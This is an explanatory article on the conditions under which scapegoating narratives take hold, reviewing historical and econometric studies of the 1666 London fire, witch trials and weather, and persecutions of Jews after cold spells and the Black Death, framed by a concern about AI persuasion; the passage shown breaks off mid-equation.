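# What conditions let scapegoating narratives take hold, and how AI persuasion could exploit them

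## What is a scapegoating narrative, and how can its causes be tested?

A scapegoating narrative is a story that blames a misfortune on a person or group that did not cause it, and so justifies acting against them. The word "scapegoat" comes from a ritual in Leviticus in which the Israelites laid their sins on a goat and sent it into the desert. Well-known cases include the witch trials of early modern Europe, the massacres of Jews during the Black Death, and the pogroms of the Russian Empire (mob violence against a minority, originally against Jews there). Many of these episodes happened in hard times. The scapegoating hypothesis, an old explanation, is that hardship itself makes people look for someone to blame, whether or not the target is connected to it. Since the early 2000s, economists and historians have tested this hypothesis against records of weather, harvests, epidemics and killings,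 with conflicting results.

Those results are also relevant to a newer fear, that someone could use AI systems to spread such stories when people are most ready to believe them. AI persuasion is a change in people's beliefs or actions that an AI system causes through text, images, speech or conversation. A threat model is a description of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and under what conditions.

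### The man who burned London

On 2 September 1666 a fire started in Thomas Farriner's bakery on Pudding Lane, and over the next few days it destroyed about 80 percent of the old City of London. Robert Hubert, a watchmaker's son from Rouen, confessed to starting it. According to the *Transcript from trial record of Robert Hubert* (2016), he made a fireball of gunpowder and brimstone and threw it into the bakery, "moved and led away by devilish instigation". The jury found him guilty, and the authorities hanged him that October.

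Hubert almost certainly had nothing to do with the fire. He said he had pushed the fireball through a window, but Clamp (2022), in *Robert Hubert and the Great Fire of London*, notes that the baker said there was no window, and that the captain of Hubert's ship later said Hubert had arrived in England two days after the fire began. The story persisted anyway. In 1681 the local ward put up a stone on the site. Its inscription, which appears in London Museum's *Great Fire Pudding Lane plaque*, blames the fire on "barbarous papists, by hand of their agent Hubert", even though Hubert was a Protestant.

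The story consists of a harm (the burnt city), a culprit (Hubert, with the Catholics behind him), a means by which the culprit could have done it (the fireball) and a remedy (hanging). These parts can be replaced, as the culprit was in this case. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Great Fire of London Was Blamed on Religious Terrorism*, Londoners first suspected the Dutch and the French, with whom England was at war, then settled on the Catholics when no invasion came.

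Some people also had a practical interest in the verdict. Martin points out in *Prof Ged Martin follows an unstable young Frenchman from Romford* that tenants had to rebuild a burnt house at their own cost unless enemy action had destroyed it. The baker, whose oven was the obvious alternative explanation for the fire, has his name under the indictment.

In *Scapegoating narratives in political economy*, Brzezinski treats narratives as subjective causal models, or beliefs about what causes what that may or may not fit the evidence. His definition of political scapegoating is broad and includes blaming outside forces that nobody controls. The historical studies cover the narrower case in which people are blamed, which can end in persecution, meaning violence, expulsion or prosecution directed at a group.

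Londoners responded to the story of the fire in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse. Some believed it privately. Late in life, the diarist John Evelyn wrote on the back of an old letter that its author was probably the father of "the villain". Others expressed it publicly, on the stone and in a 1667 pamphlet with a picture of Hubert and a Jesuit handling a grenade. Mobs also turned violent. One wrecked a Dutch baker's shop, another nearly hanged a Swedish diplomat, and a third almost tore apart a Frenchman after mistaking his tennis balls for bombs. The fourth response was the official prosecution of Hubert.

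These can change independently. The Earl of Clarendon, then Lord Chancellor, wrote that nobody at Hubert's trial, including the judges, believed him guilty, but the court convicted him. Expression can also change while belief does not. *Scapegoating during Crises* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an economic crisis gives intolerant people a respectable-sounding reason to voice a prejudice they already had, so they face less social disapproval for it.

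The historical studies draw on court registers and chronicles, which record prosecutions and massacres rather than what people believed. If witch trials doubled in a cold decade, more villagers may have feared witches, or a new court willing to hear the charge may have opened.

### Why hardship might produce blame

In 1939 five Yale psychologists, including John Dollard and Neal Miller, proposed in *Frustration and Aggression* that all aggression results from frustration and that all frustration leads to some form of aggression. By frustration they meant interference with something a person is trying to do. In *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis*, Miller, Sears and colleagues (1941) called the second claim unfortunate and replaced it with a weaker one, that frustration prompts several possible responses, including aggression. People try the strongest response first. If a nonaggressive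 response works, the frustration eases and no aggression follows. If it keeps failing, they try the next strongest, so aggression becomes more likely the longer the frustration lasts. Fear of punishment can hold aggression back.

Psychologists use the term displacement for aggression that is redirected at people who did nothing to provoke it. *Minor Studies of Aggression* (Hovland and Sears, 1940), which compared lynchings with economic indices, argued that people cannot attack a depression itself. They could attack merchants or landlords instead, but those targets can retaliate, so the anger moves to people who cannot. This explanation predicts that attacks rise with hardship, fall on groups that cannot hit back, and become rarer where state capacity (a government's ability to tax, enforce its laws and protect people) is high.

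The risk of retaliation matters more here than weakness itself. Hovland and Sears cite figures covering sixty years of American presidential elections, in which the party in power won seven of the eight elections that followed wetter than normal terms and lost six of the seven that followed drier ones. Presidents are powerful and do not control the rain, but people can vote against them without risking retaliation.

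Berkowitz's review, *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), found that some experiments supported the core idea that frustration leads to aggression, while others did not. Gordon Allport, whose work in the 1940s and 1950s shaped the study of prejudice, thought that people also blame others to relieve their own guilt and to keep the world looking orderly. In *Scapegoating of ethnic minorities* (2021), Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues draw a more usable prediction from this tradition, that people redirect their aggression when the true source of their anger goes unpunished. If so, punishing the real culprit should protect bystanders, but some harms, such as droughts, have no culprit to punish.

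In all of this, the anger comes first and the story is something of an excuse. The social psychologist Peter Glick gave the story a much larger role. In *Sacrificial lambs dressed in wolves' clothing* (2002), he argued that when a widespread calamity has no clear cause, people adopt an ideology that blames it on some group's actions and offers a cure, which is to punish or eliminate the group. The explanation is only believable if the group seems both able and willing to have done the damage. Cuddy, in *The Psychology of Anti-Semitism*, quotes Glick's remark that such ideologies "must necessarily exaggerate the perceived competence of the scapegoated group". So Glick expects people to attack groups they see as capable and malicious, whereas Allport expected them to attack the weak.

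Historical evidence of who was attacked often can't settle which theory is right. A middleman minority, meaning one concentrated in trade or moneylending between other groups, can look powerful to its neighbours and still be unable to defend itself, so attacks on it fit both theories. Jews in much of medieval Europe were roughly in this position. A better test is whether the accusation was already circulating before the hardship began, because Glick's account requires a story for people to take up, while displaced anger can occur without one.

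In 2012, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues tested the causes of scapegoating in the laboratory in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*. In their model, people may blame someone else for two separate reasons. They may want to escape guilt over a harm they helped cause, or they may feel powerless because a harm has no known cause, and a culprit gives them something they can understand and act against.

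To test this, the researchers gave 114 people on a Midwestern campus one of three questionnaires. One made them dwell on their own part in environmental destruction, another described the destruction as coming from unknown sources, and the third had nothing to do with the environment. Everyone then rated how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment, on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings averaged 3.94 in the third group, 4.53 among people who had dwelt on their own part, and 4.66 among those who had read about unknown sources. The last two averages are about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations above the third group's, which are sizeable gaps (a standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average). Guilt statistically accounted for part of the first gap only, and a lower sense of control for part of the second only.

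A later experiment with 64 students varied the culprit. Among students who had read that climate change had unknown causes, those then asked about oil companies felt more in control of their lives (4.81 out of 6) than those asked about the Amish (4.11). That favours Glick, since the Amish are not a plausible culprit for climate change. Among students who had read that their own generation was responsible, a chance to blame oil companies reduced their guilt, but also reduced their willingness to act on the problem from 3.57 to 2.74.

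Oil companies do contribute to climate change. Rothschild and colleagues define scapegoating as *inordinate* blame, but the experiments don't establish how much blame is warranted, so some of these students may have been reasoning sensibly. Each condition also had only about 16 students. The two motives are plausible and the evidence for them is suggestive, but answering a campus questionnaire is very different from joining a mob.

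René Girard, a French literary critic, proposed the most ambitious of these theories. He argued that people copy one another's desires, so they end up wanting the same things and fighting over them. When the fighting threatens the whole community, everyone turns on a single victim, and the shared violence restores peace. This works only if the participants believe the victim is guilty, so they leave behind myths told from the persecutors' side. In the standard example, the Oedipus myth, Thebes suffers a plague, discovers that Oedipus has killed his father and married his mother, and drives him out.

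In *The scapegoat*, Girard compares the Oedipus myth to a fourteenth-century poem by Guillaume de Machaut, who blamed the Black Death on Jews poisoning wells and described their killing with approval. The plots are very similar. Nobody today believes Machaut's charge, which is a reason to doubt the one against Oedipus too.

Girard wanted to read all myths as accounts of scapegoating violence, but plenty of myths contain no violence. His answer was that communities erase the traces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Girard (1923—2015)* gives the objection that if violent and peaceful myths both confirm the theory, no evidence could ever count against it. In *Deceit, Desire, and the Literature Professor*, Landy rejects Girard's claim that every community began with an actual murder, asking "What are the chances? And who could know?" He does not dispute the ordinary idea that communities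 sometimes vent their frustrations on innocent people.

Girard's habit of asking who wrote the record is the part of his work worth keeping. Persecutors or their sympathisers wrote many of the chronicles historians use, so a chronicler's explanation of why the mob attacked may be part of the scapegoating narrative.

### Getting from bad years to causes

Anyone can find an anecdote to suit any of these theories. A list of persecutions in bad years proves little, because bad years were common and most may have passed without persecution. Mols and Jetten also argue that hostility between groups can be just as common in prosperous times. Researchers therefore need the baseline rate, which is how often persecution happens in an ordinary place and year. They estimate it from panel data, which are records of the same places over many years, including the years without persecution.

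Next, researchers have to account for differences between places. A town with poor soil and a long tradition of hating its minority will have both more hunger and more attacks, even if neither causes the other. A place fixed effect removes these lasting differences by comparing each town with its own average. A year fixed effect removes whatever affected every town at once, such as a war. Suppose one town averages four attacks a decade and another averages one. In a decade when a cold spell strikes only the first town, it has seven attacks and the second has two. The first town is three attacks above its average and the second is one above, so the estimate attributes the difference of two attacks to the cold.

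Fixed effects cannot remove a factor that changes in one town at one time, such as an army that burns the fields and stirs up hatred in the same summer. Causation can also run backwards, as when a town expels its merchants and food prices rise as a result. Weather is useful because people do not choose it. Unrest in a medieval town could not cause a late frost, so a frost works as a natural experiment, in which a shock (a sudden change for the worse) is distributed more or less as if a researcher had tossed a coin. But neighbouring towns share the same frost, so a hundred towns may amount to far fewer than a hundred separate tests.

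Much of the dispute in this field is about whether hardship does its damage alone or only in combination with political turmoil, a period when people doubt who will rule or whether rules will hold. The standard tool for this is a regression with an interaction term:

y = a + bH + cT + d(H×T)

Here y is the number of attacks, H is 1 if the harvest failed and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 in turmoil and 0 in calm. (With fixed effects, each town and each year gets its own adjustment to a.) Take these invented figures for attacks per 100 towns per year:

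| | Calm (T = 0) | Turmoil (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest (H = 0) | 2 | 5 |
| Failed harvest (H = 1) | 3 | 14 |

The baseline a is 2 attacks. A failed harvest in calm times adds 1, so b = 1. Turmoil with a normal harvest adds 3, so c = 3. Towns with both have 14 attacks, 8 more than the 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 they would have if the two effects simply added up. These 8 extra attacks are the interaction effect d, the effect two conditions have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. A failed harvest therefore adds b + d = 9 attacks in turmoil, compared with 1 in calm times.

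A researcher who ignored turmoil would average two different effects together. If turmoil came in one year out of ten, regardless of the harvest, failed harvests would appear to add 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 attacks, when they actually add 1 without turmoil and 9 with it. But estimating d is hard. If harvests also fail one year in ten, only about ten observations in a thousand have both conditions, and at the rate in the table those ten would contain one or two attacks, so a single well-documented massacre could change the estimate substantially.

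Weather makes H close to random, but T has no similar source of randomness. In times of turmoil, garrisons also leave and courts stop sitting, so a large d shows that hardship was more dangerous in those periods, but not which feature of them was responsible.

Even if a study overcomes all of these problems and finds that cold years raised attacks on a minority, it does not follow that people blamed the minority for the cold. Hungry people rob whoever has food or silver. Debtors who cannot pay after a bad harvest gain from a moneylender's death. A ruler short of taxes may stop paying for protection, or seize the minority's property. Realistic conflict theory, one of the subjects of *From Realistic Conflict to Relative Deprivation*, attributes hostility between groups to incompatible goals and competition for scarce resources, neither of which requires a false story. In any of these cases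 the weather would predict the violence, and someone could have added the accusation afterwards as a cover.

To tell attacks motivated by blame from attacks motivated by robbery, researchers need other evidence: whether the attackers burned debt records, whether the violence was worse where the minority lent money, what people accused the victims of, and when the accusation began to spread. Witch trials are hard to interpret for a different reason, because many villagers believed that witches could send hail and frost, which made bad weather the alleged crime. A link between cold and trials would therefore not show that other kinds of hardship would also have led to trials.

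## Did cold weather and poor harvests cause witch trials?

European courts tried roughly 100,000 to 110,000 people for witchcraft between about 1400 and 1750, and executed about half of them. *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) gives this as the consensus among historians. Much larger figures still circulate. *Witchcraft, Weather and Economic Growth in Renaissance Europe* (Oster, 2004), the best-known economic study of the subject, begins with "as many as one million" executions, about twenty times the consensus. Its results don't depend on that total, because they come from separate counts of trials.

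Sixty percent of accused witches went on trial between 1560 and 1630, and more than half were tried within 300 miles of Strasbourg. Spain, Italy and Portugal largely avoided witch trials. Bad weather was much more widespread than the trials, which makes it hard to explain them by the weather.

Weather is still a plausible cause, because many Europeans thought witches controlled it. In a ninth-century letter, Archbishop Agobard called this a foolish opinion of the masses. By the 1480s many churchmen believed it too, and the *Malleus maleficarum*, a manual for witch-hunters, had a chapter on how witches raise hailstorms.

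In the 1990s the historian Wolfgang Behringer connected this belief in weather magic to the Little Ice Age, a period from about the fourteenth century to the early nineteenth when temperatures were roughly 1°C lower than in the centuries before. Cold summers ruined crops, and people who believed in weather magic blamed witches for the damage. Behringer called witchcraft "the unique crime of the Little Ice Age" (quoted in News On 6, *Historian suggests climate change, witch persecutions linked*). The climate historian Pfister (2007) later endorsed the connection.

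Behringer's most striking case comes from Franconia, in southern Germany, where a frost on 27 May 1626 killed the vines and grain around Bamberg and Würzburg. Hudson (2016), in *Witch Trials*, quotes a chronicler who wrote that the common people wailed and asked why their prince had waited so long to punish the witches for spoiling the crops. A great witch-hunt followed and lasted until 1630. Their complaint had every part of a scapegoating narrative, and it came from ordinary people who wanted the authorities to act.

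But one case proves little, and the broad timing fits only one of the two coldest stretches of the Little Ice Age. Oster dates these to the 1590s and to 1680–1730. The 1590s were close to a peak for witch trials. But in Leeson and Russ's counts, trials fell steeply around 1650 and were back to their early-1500s level by about 1700, in the middle of the second cold stretch.

### Did colder decades have more trials?

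Oster collected trial counts from 11 regions, including Finland, Hungary, Scotland and Geneva, for the years 1520 to 1770. She added them up by decade, because most temperature records were no more detailed than that, and compared each region's trials and weather with its own average. A decade that was one standard deviation colder had about 0.2 standard deviations more trials. The result barely changed when she added decade fixed effects or left out any one region.

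This effect is modest and rests on less evidence than it seems to. Oster's appendix shows that the 11 regions share only four temperature records in her main index. For example, she uses England's winters for Scotland and Switzerland's temperatures for Paris. With decade fixed effects, the estimate comes from comparing these four records with one another. None of the regions is German, although Germany accounts for 38 percent of the people in Leeson and Russ's data.

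Oster had yearly figures only for Geneva. She compared the number of trials each year with the average temperature of the previous three years, and found that a temperature rise of one standard deviation went with 0.39 standard deviations fewer trials. The result is significant only at the 8 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong about 8 times in 100. Because there is no other city for comparison, anything else that changed in Geneva over the same years could be responsible. Oster warned against relying heavily on the result.

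Leeson and Russ built a much larger dataset, covering 43,240 people tried in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They repeated Oster's test with her weather data, first for the seven countries that contained her regions and then with Germany added. Colder decades had more trials, by 8 to 16 percent for each standard deviation, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Leeson and Russ's result is compatible with Oster's. Oster compared each region with its own average. Leeson and Russ's weather regressions have decade fixed effects but no country fixed effects, so the huge, lasting gap between countries such as Switzerland and England stays in the data as noise. With Germany included, their 95 percent range runs from about 12 percent fewer trials to about 55 percent more, which easily includes a modest effect like Oster's. They acknowledge that their result does not disprove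 the weather hypothesis, since old weather records are poor and the decade fixed effects may absorb much of the variation. The result does count against the idea that cold was the main cause.

Hudson's study looks like the strongest evidence that weather caused witch trials. It covers about 30,000 accusations in 355 regions between 1500 and 1760, with temperature and rainfall for each season of each year. According to its abstract, a one-degree temperature shock nearly quadruples witch trials in any given year, but there are two problems with that statement.

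Hudson measures a temperature "shock" by adding up how far each season's temperature was from normal in either direction, so a heatwave counts as much as a freeze. The predicted near-quadrupling of trials in Geneva, from 0.529 a year to just over 2, follows from Hudson's coefficients only if a one-degree shock occurs in the year of the trials and in each of the four years before. One degree is also nearly three times the standard deviation of these shocks. The effect of a single one-degree shock is much smaller, though still large. It goes with about 18 percent more trials in the same year and about 42 percent more three years later.

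When Hudson separated the seasons, cooler springs and summers were associated with more trials, as expected if ruined crops were the cause. But so were warmer autumns and winters, which makes little sense for farming. Hudson suggests that plague might explain this, because cold winters check the fleas that carry it. However, the seasonal estimates are probably picking up something other than the weather's effect on people. As a check, Hudson added the weather of the following two years, which cannot have caused trials that had already happened. Future weather made no difference for the overall temperature shock, but in the seasonal version, next year's autumn and winter temperatures predicted this year's trials about as well as last year's did.

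If hunger was the link between cold and trials, food prices should predict trials better than temperature. The evidence conflicts. Hudson reports that Baten and Woitek, two economic historians who studied Germany, England and Scotland, found that a 10 percent rise in grain prices went with 5 to 8 percent more trials. Hudson's own tests mostly showed no link between grain prices and trials, perhaps because high prices hurt people who bought grain and helped farmers who sold it.

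Leeson and Russ found that poverty predicted witch trials better than weather did, though not consistently. Less urbanised countries, which they treat as poorer, had more trials. When they measured poverty by craftsmen's wages instead, a one-standard-deviation fall in wages was associated with 67 percent more people tried, but the relationship disappeared when they counted people tried per million inhabitants. They also had urbanisation figures only once a century, so they could show that poorer countries tried more witches but not that a bad harvest set off a hunt.

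### Why courts agreed to hear the charge

All of these studies count trials, and a trial needed a willing court as well as an angry villager. In Lorraine, it took ten years on average to get from suspicion to a trial, according to research by the historian Robin Briggs that Hudson cites.

The case of Janet Macmurdoch of Dumfries, described in *Elites, Weather Shocks, and Witchcraft Trials in Scotland* (Christian 2017), is typical of the delay. Her landlord seized her livestock over unpaid rent, she cursed him, and his child later died. He dated his accusation to 1665, and other neighbours had complaints going back to 1664, but the court did not try and execute her until 1671. A failed harvest might well have left her unable to pay the rent, but it would be very hard to detect that link in a table of yearly trials and temperatures.

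Leeson and Russ think the churches had their own reason for prosecuting witches, which was to attract followers. Before the Reformation, the Catholic Church had almost no rivals, and it dealt with those by force. Once Protestantism took hold in a region, force no longer worked, and each church had to win people over. Villagers already feared witches and wanted to be rid of them. By prosecuting witches, a church could show that it had the will and the power to protect people from the Devil.

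On this account, witch trials advertised a church's power to protect people from witches. Executions drew hundreds or thousands of spectators, and officials read out the charges. The supposed protection also benefited neighbours who belonged to the other church, which could help win them over. Most of the accused belonged to the same church as their prosecutors, so the trials were not simply a way to kill religious opponents. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, where the Reformation gained little ground, the Church could still attack its opponents directly through the Inquisition and had little use for witch trials; Portugal executed seven people for witchcraft in total.

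To test this, Leeson and Russ counted 424 battles in Europe's religious wars as a measure of how fiercely the churches were competing. Each extra battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 percent more people tried. When they compared each country with its own average, the figure fell to about 3 percent, still clearly above zero. Battles did not predict trials one or two decades earlier, so this result passes the kind of check that Hudson's seasonal results fail.

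But battles are a rough measure of competition for worshippers. Switzerland had 4 battles and tried 9,796 people, while the Netherlands had 54 and tried 369. Battles also kill officials and weaken rulers, so the correlation could come from political turmoil rather than advertising. Hudson found that fighting within a region sharply reduced trials there. The two findings are compatible if religious conflict made people in a country keener to hunt witches, but nearby armies prevented courts from sitting.

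Leeson and Russ report that at Christmas 1628, during the same hunts Behringer describes, the Protestants of Wertheim petitioned their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were already doing so. Behringer traces the demand for those hunts to the frost of 1626, while Leeson and Russ attribute their spread to religious rivalry. These explanations are compatible, since the frost led people to demand trials and religious rivalry led rulers who could have ignored them to agree.

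### Who paid, and who could refuse

Money mattered as well. In 1596, imprisoning a suspected witch in Aberdeen cost £20 Scots, or 120 days' wages for a labourer earning 40 pence a day. Local landowners and merchants paid most of it, since few suspects owned anything worth seizing. Christian argues that prosecutions should therefore have risen when landowners and merchants were doing well.

Christian's data cover 3,098 suspects in Scottish counties between 1563 and 1727, along with summer temperatures estimated from tree rings and similar sources. Warmer weather, which was good for Scottish farming, was associated with more trials, the opposite of Oster's result. When the average temperature over five years was one standard deviation higher, trials were 0.06 standard deviations higher, a small effect that is larger in some versions of the test. High prices for wool and herring, which earned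 money for the local elite, were also associated with more trials, but high prices for oats, the food of the poor, were not.

The evidence on oats is weaker than it sounds because several of the estimates are about as large as those for wool and herring, only less precise, and some point the other way. Christian has reasonable evidence that prosperous elites tried more witches, but rather little evidence that the hardship of the poor made no difference. Prosperity and hardship could both have contributed, since the poor may have made more accusations in bad years while the rich paid for more trials in good ones.

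Johnson and Koyama (2014) point out in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* that the ordinary rules of evidence in France made witchcraft almost impossible to prove. Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist who wanted more prosecutions, complained that under regular procedure "not one of a million witches would be accused and punished". Local judges got round this by using torture and accepting testimony from children. They lived among the people demanding trials, while the king's judges were further away and worried more about panics getting out of hand.

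Johnson and Koyama expected trials to decline as the central government grew stronger, and they used taxes per person to measure its strength. Across 21 French regions between 1550 and 1700, a one-standard-deviation increase in taxes was associated with about half as many trials. Twelve regions held trials between 1550 and 1609, seven between 1610 and 1649, and only three after 1650. But something else may have changed in the same regions as taxes rose, such as educated judges losing their belief in witches. A few regions also account for most of the trials.

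Leeson and Russ tested the same idea on six countries and found that low taxes were associated with more people being tried for witchcraft, but not with more people being tried per million inhabitants.

Scotland shows why state capacity might not always protect people. The Privy Council in Edinburgh reviewed cases and had to approve local trials. Yet in Leeson and Russ's data, Scotland tried about 5,090 people per million inhabitants, compared with about 225 in France. Central control helped in France because the central courts were sceptical. In Scotland, witchcraft was a crime under national law, and the central authorities were often willing to let trials go ahead.

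### Killings without a court

In modern Tanzania, the link between bad weather and witch killings can be tested without the influence of judges, fees or bishops. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel, 2005) studied 67 villages in Meatu, a poor farming district where people kill elderly women they accuse of witchcraft. Village councils reported 65 witch murders and 68 other murders between 1992 and 2002. Nearly all the victims of the witch murders were women, their average age was about 58, and the killers were typically relatives.

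Witch murders were twice as common in years of drought or flood as in other years, while other murders did not increase. Because Miguel compared each village with itself from year to year, this is better evidence of cause and effect than anything from early modern Europe. But villages averaged only about 0.09 witch murders a year, so even when the rate doubled, most had none in a year of drought or flood.

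Miguel does not think the killers were looking for someone to blame for the rain. He compared extreme rainfall with epidemics of diseases such as cholera and measles. People in the district believe that witches can cause both, so if the killers were scapegoating, murders should rise after either. Epidemics were nearly as common as extreme rainfall, but witch murders did not rise with them. Unlike the epidemics, extreme rainfall made people poorer. Villages with a drought or flood spent about $51 less per person that year, compared with a district average of $197.

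A survey of 182 people in the district supports the same conclusion. Asked what accusations usually lead to an attack on a supposed witch, 95.1 percent mentioned causing a death, 4.9 percent mentioned causing drought, and nobody mentioned floods. So the families who killed in drought years were probably not accusing their victims of stopping the rain. Miguel argues that poor families were under pressure to get rid of a member who ate more than she produced, and that a sincere belief in her guilt made the murder easier to justify to themselves and their neighbours.

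This is serious evidence against the simple form of the scapegoating hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive, because with only 65 murders a moderate effect of epidemics could easily go unnoticed. The timing of the murders also fits poorly with the hunger explanation. If families killed to save food, the murders should cluster before the harvest, when stores ran out, but many took place in June and July, when new food was coming in. Whatever the motive, the accusation of witchcraft led villagers to tolerate murders of grandmothers that they would not otherwise have excused. The courts convicted only seven of the 1,622 people arrested over witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s.

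### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

| Study | Places and years | Weather measure | Outcome | Result for weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oster | 11 European regions, 1520–1770, by decade | Temperature or harshness of winter | Trials | More trials when colder |
| Leeson and Russ | 7 or 8 countries, 1520–1769, by decade | Oster's data | People tried | No clear link |
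| Hudson | 355 European regions, 1500–1760, by year | Temperature and rainfall by season | Accusations | More after unusual temperatures, with mixed results by season |
| Christian | Scottish counties, 1563–1727, by year | Summer temperature, averaged over several years | Trials | More trials when warmer |
| Miguel | 67 Tanzanian villages, 1992–2002, by year | Drought or flood, as village councils recalled it | Killings | About twice as many in bad years |

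Oster's and Leeson and Russ's data are grouped by decade, so they are better at detecting the effects of a cold climate than those of a failed harvest. Famines come from one or two terrible years, and a decade can be slightly colder than usual without including such a year. Yearly data can show individual bad harvests, but the long delay between a misfortune and a trial makes the two hard to match. Miguel avoids both problems because his data are yearly and the killings usually happened in the same year as the extreme rainfall.

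The choice of season may matter even more. Oster often had to use winter harshness in place of temperature, and she found a somewhat stronger link between cold and trials when she used winters alone. In Hudson's data, however, cold winters go with fewer trials, and only cold springs and summers go with more. Crops grow in spring and summer, so winter cold is also a poor guide to whether people were hungry. Even if Oster's correlation is real, it is weak evidence for her explanation.

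The remaining disagreement arises partly because the studies cover different events. In Meatu a family could act on an accusation within weeks, whereas in Scotland acting on one required money, local officials and permission from Edinburgh. If hardship made people more willing to accuse but less able to prosecute, the number of trials could go up or down, depending on which effect was larger. Oster and Christian may both be right about the places they studied.

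A moderate version of Behringer's argument is still plausible. People did blame witches for frost and hail, and cold growing seasons probably led to more trials in parts of northern and central Europe. But weather cannot explain why some cold places tried thousands of people and others hardly any. The willingness of courts and rulers to prosecute explains that difference better, though it is unclear whether religious rivalry, money or weak central control mattered most. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt*, a 2024 study of how witch-hunting spread, also starts from the view that climate, political strife, weak control over judges and religious rivalry together produced the hunts.

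None of these studies properly tests whether a bad harvest was more dangerous when combined with political turmoil. Christian comes closest, finding that temperature had a stronger effect on Scottish trials during five national crises, but the effect is of *good* weather. Also, Scottish authorities prosecuted about a fifth of all the suspects in the data during one of those crises, in 1661 and 1662, just after an English occupation ended. They held only two trials in 1660, then prosecuted 612 people over the next two years.

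## Did cold seasons and plague lead to attacks on Jews before 1800?

Unlike with accused witches, rulers in medieval Europe had a financial reason to protect Jews. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, so Jews did much of the lending, and rulers taxed the proceeds heavily. In return, rulers promised to keep them safe. People at the time compared Jews to sponges that soaked up the population's money until the ruler squeezed it out.

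Nobody could force a ruler to keep his promise to protect Jews in return for taxes. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama argue in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (2017) that this made the arrangement vulnerable to bad harvests. In normal times, a ruler could expect decades of taxes from a Jewish community, which were worth more than anything he could seize at once. After several poor harvests, hungry peasants might rebel, so protecting an unpopular minority became more dangerous. The ruler's other income also fell, because rents and taxes depended on the crop, and this made Jewish property more tempting to seize. A strong ruler could put down the unrest and wait for a better year, but a weak one might let the mob attack Jews, or expel them himself and take their property before the mob could.

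The Shepherds' Crusade of 1320 fits this account well. In 1315 the French crown let Jews settle in the kingdom again, on condition that they lend money and act as its fiscal agents. Harvests were then disastrous until 1321. In 1320 bands of peasants known as the Pastoureaux, or shepherds, attacked royal castles in Normandy and around Paris, then marched south and attacked Jews in Toulouse, Cahors, Albi and many other towns. The king protected the Jews where he could, but there were massacres wherever his authority was weak.

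The shepherds' motives are unclear. Peasants had been holding religious processions to end the famine, and contemporaries reported that people who owed money to Jews had encouraged the attackers. The historian David Nirenberg, whom Anderson and colleagues cite, thinks the shepherds understood that a tax on Jewish lenders ultimately fell on Christian borrowers. On that reading, killing Jews was a way of attacking the king, which would explain why the shepherds attacked his castles first.

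### Cold growing seasons

To see whether such cases were typical, Anderson and colleagues collected data on 1,366 persecutions of Jews (821 expulsions and 545 pogroms) in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They divided the seven centuries into five-year periods and left out periods when a city had no Jewish community. Then they tested whether persecution was more likely after five years of cold growing seasons, using temperatures estimated by climate scientists from tree rings, ice cores and old documents. They used fixed effects for both cities and periods.

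When the growing season was about a third of a degree colder than usual (one standard deviation), the chance that a city with a Jewish community would persecute it in the next five years rose from about 2 percent to between 3 and 3.5 percent. The cold raised the risk by at least half, but persecution was still rare.

Even that is probably too high. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492 and Portugal in 1497, and the data count each of these royal decisions as a separate expulsion in every town it affected. Without the Spanish and Portuguese expulsions, the number after a cold period falls to about 25 in 1,000.

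The effect on violence that did not end in expulsion is smaller but more consistent. Subtracting the published estimate for expulsions from the one for all persecutions gives about 3 extra cities in 1,000, on top of a baseline of about 8, whether or not Spain and Portugal are included. Anderson and colleagues don't test this difference separately, so its margin of error is unknown.

Future temperatures did not predict persecutions, so the main result passes the check that Hudson's seasonal results on witch trials failed. But the result is weaker in yearly data. With both city and year fixed effects, the yearly estimate has the same sign but is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This may be partly because some dates are uncertain. Cologne, for example, decided in 1423 not to renew its Jews' residence permit and expelled them in 1424.

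Cold added about 15 persecutions per 1,000 cities in weak states, compared with about 7 elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues measured state strength with an index of how long each modern country's territory had had its own government and how much of the territory that government ruled. This is a rough measure of state capacity. A king could rule an old state and still have no soldiers to send to a Jewish quarter, and places split among many small rulers, such as Germany, tend to score low however capable their rulers were. Cold also seemed to increase persecutions more where soil was poor, as we would expect if cold led to attacks by causing hunger, but the difference is not statistically clear once the comparison includes period fixed effects.

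After about 1600 the link between cold and persecution disappeared, and persecution became much rarer in western Europe. German cities had 335 persecutions before 1600 and 24 afterwards. Adjusted for the number of years each city had a Jewish community, the rate fell more than sixfold. There is little sign that people had come to hate Jews any less. Anderson and colleagues attribute these changes mostly to stronger states, which were better at suppressing unrest and had other sources of revenue.

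Cold may also have caused less hunger after 1600. In the simplest comparison, a growing season one degree colder raised wheat prices by about 25 percent before 1600 and by about 7 percent afterwards, although stricter comparisons leave the gap uncertain. Persecution did not decline in Poland, where cities had 47 persecutions before 1600 and 66 afterwards, almost the same rate per year. The worst massacres of the period took place nearby, during the mid-seventeenth-century Khmelnytsky Uprising, when Ukraine broke away from Poland-Lithuania. These massacres support the argument about state capacity, though a war of that size would have endangered a minority regardless of the weather.

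### The Black Death

The plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 killed about 40 percent of Europe's population within five years. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, studied 124 towns that had a Jewish community and a surviving estimate of how many people died. Between 1347 and 1352, 58 of these towns (47 percent) persecuted their Jews, compared with about 2 percent in an ordinary five-year period. This increase is far larger than the effect of a cold spell.

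If people blamed Jews in proportion to their suffering, the towns that lost the most people should have been the most dangerous. In fact they were the safest. The relationship that Jedwab and colleagues estimated is

P = 0.831 − 0.009M

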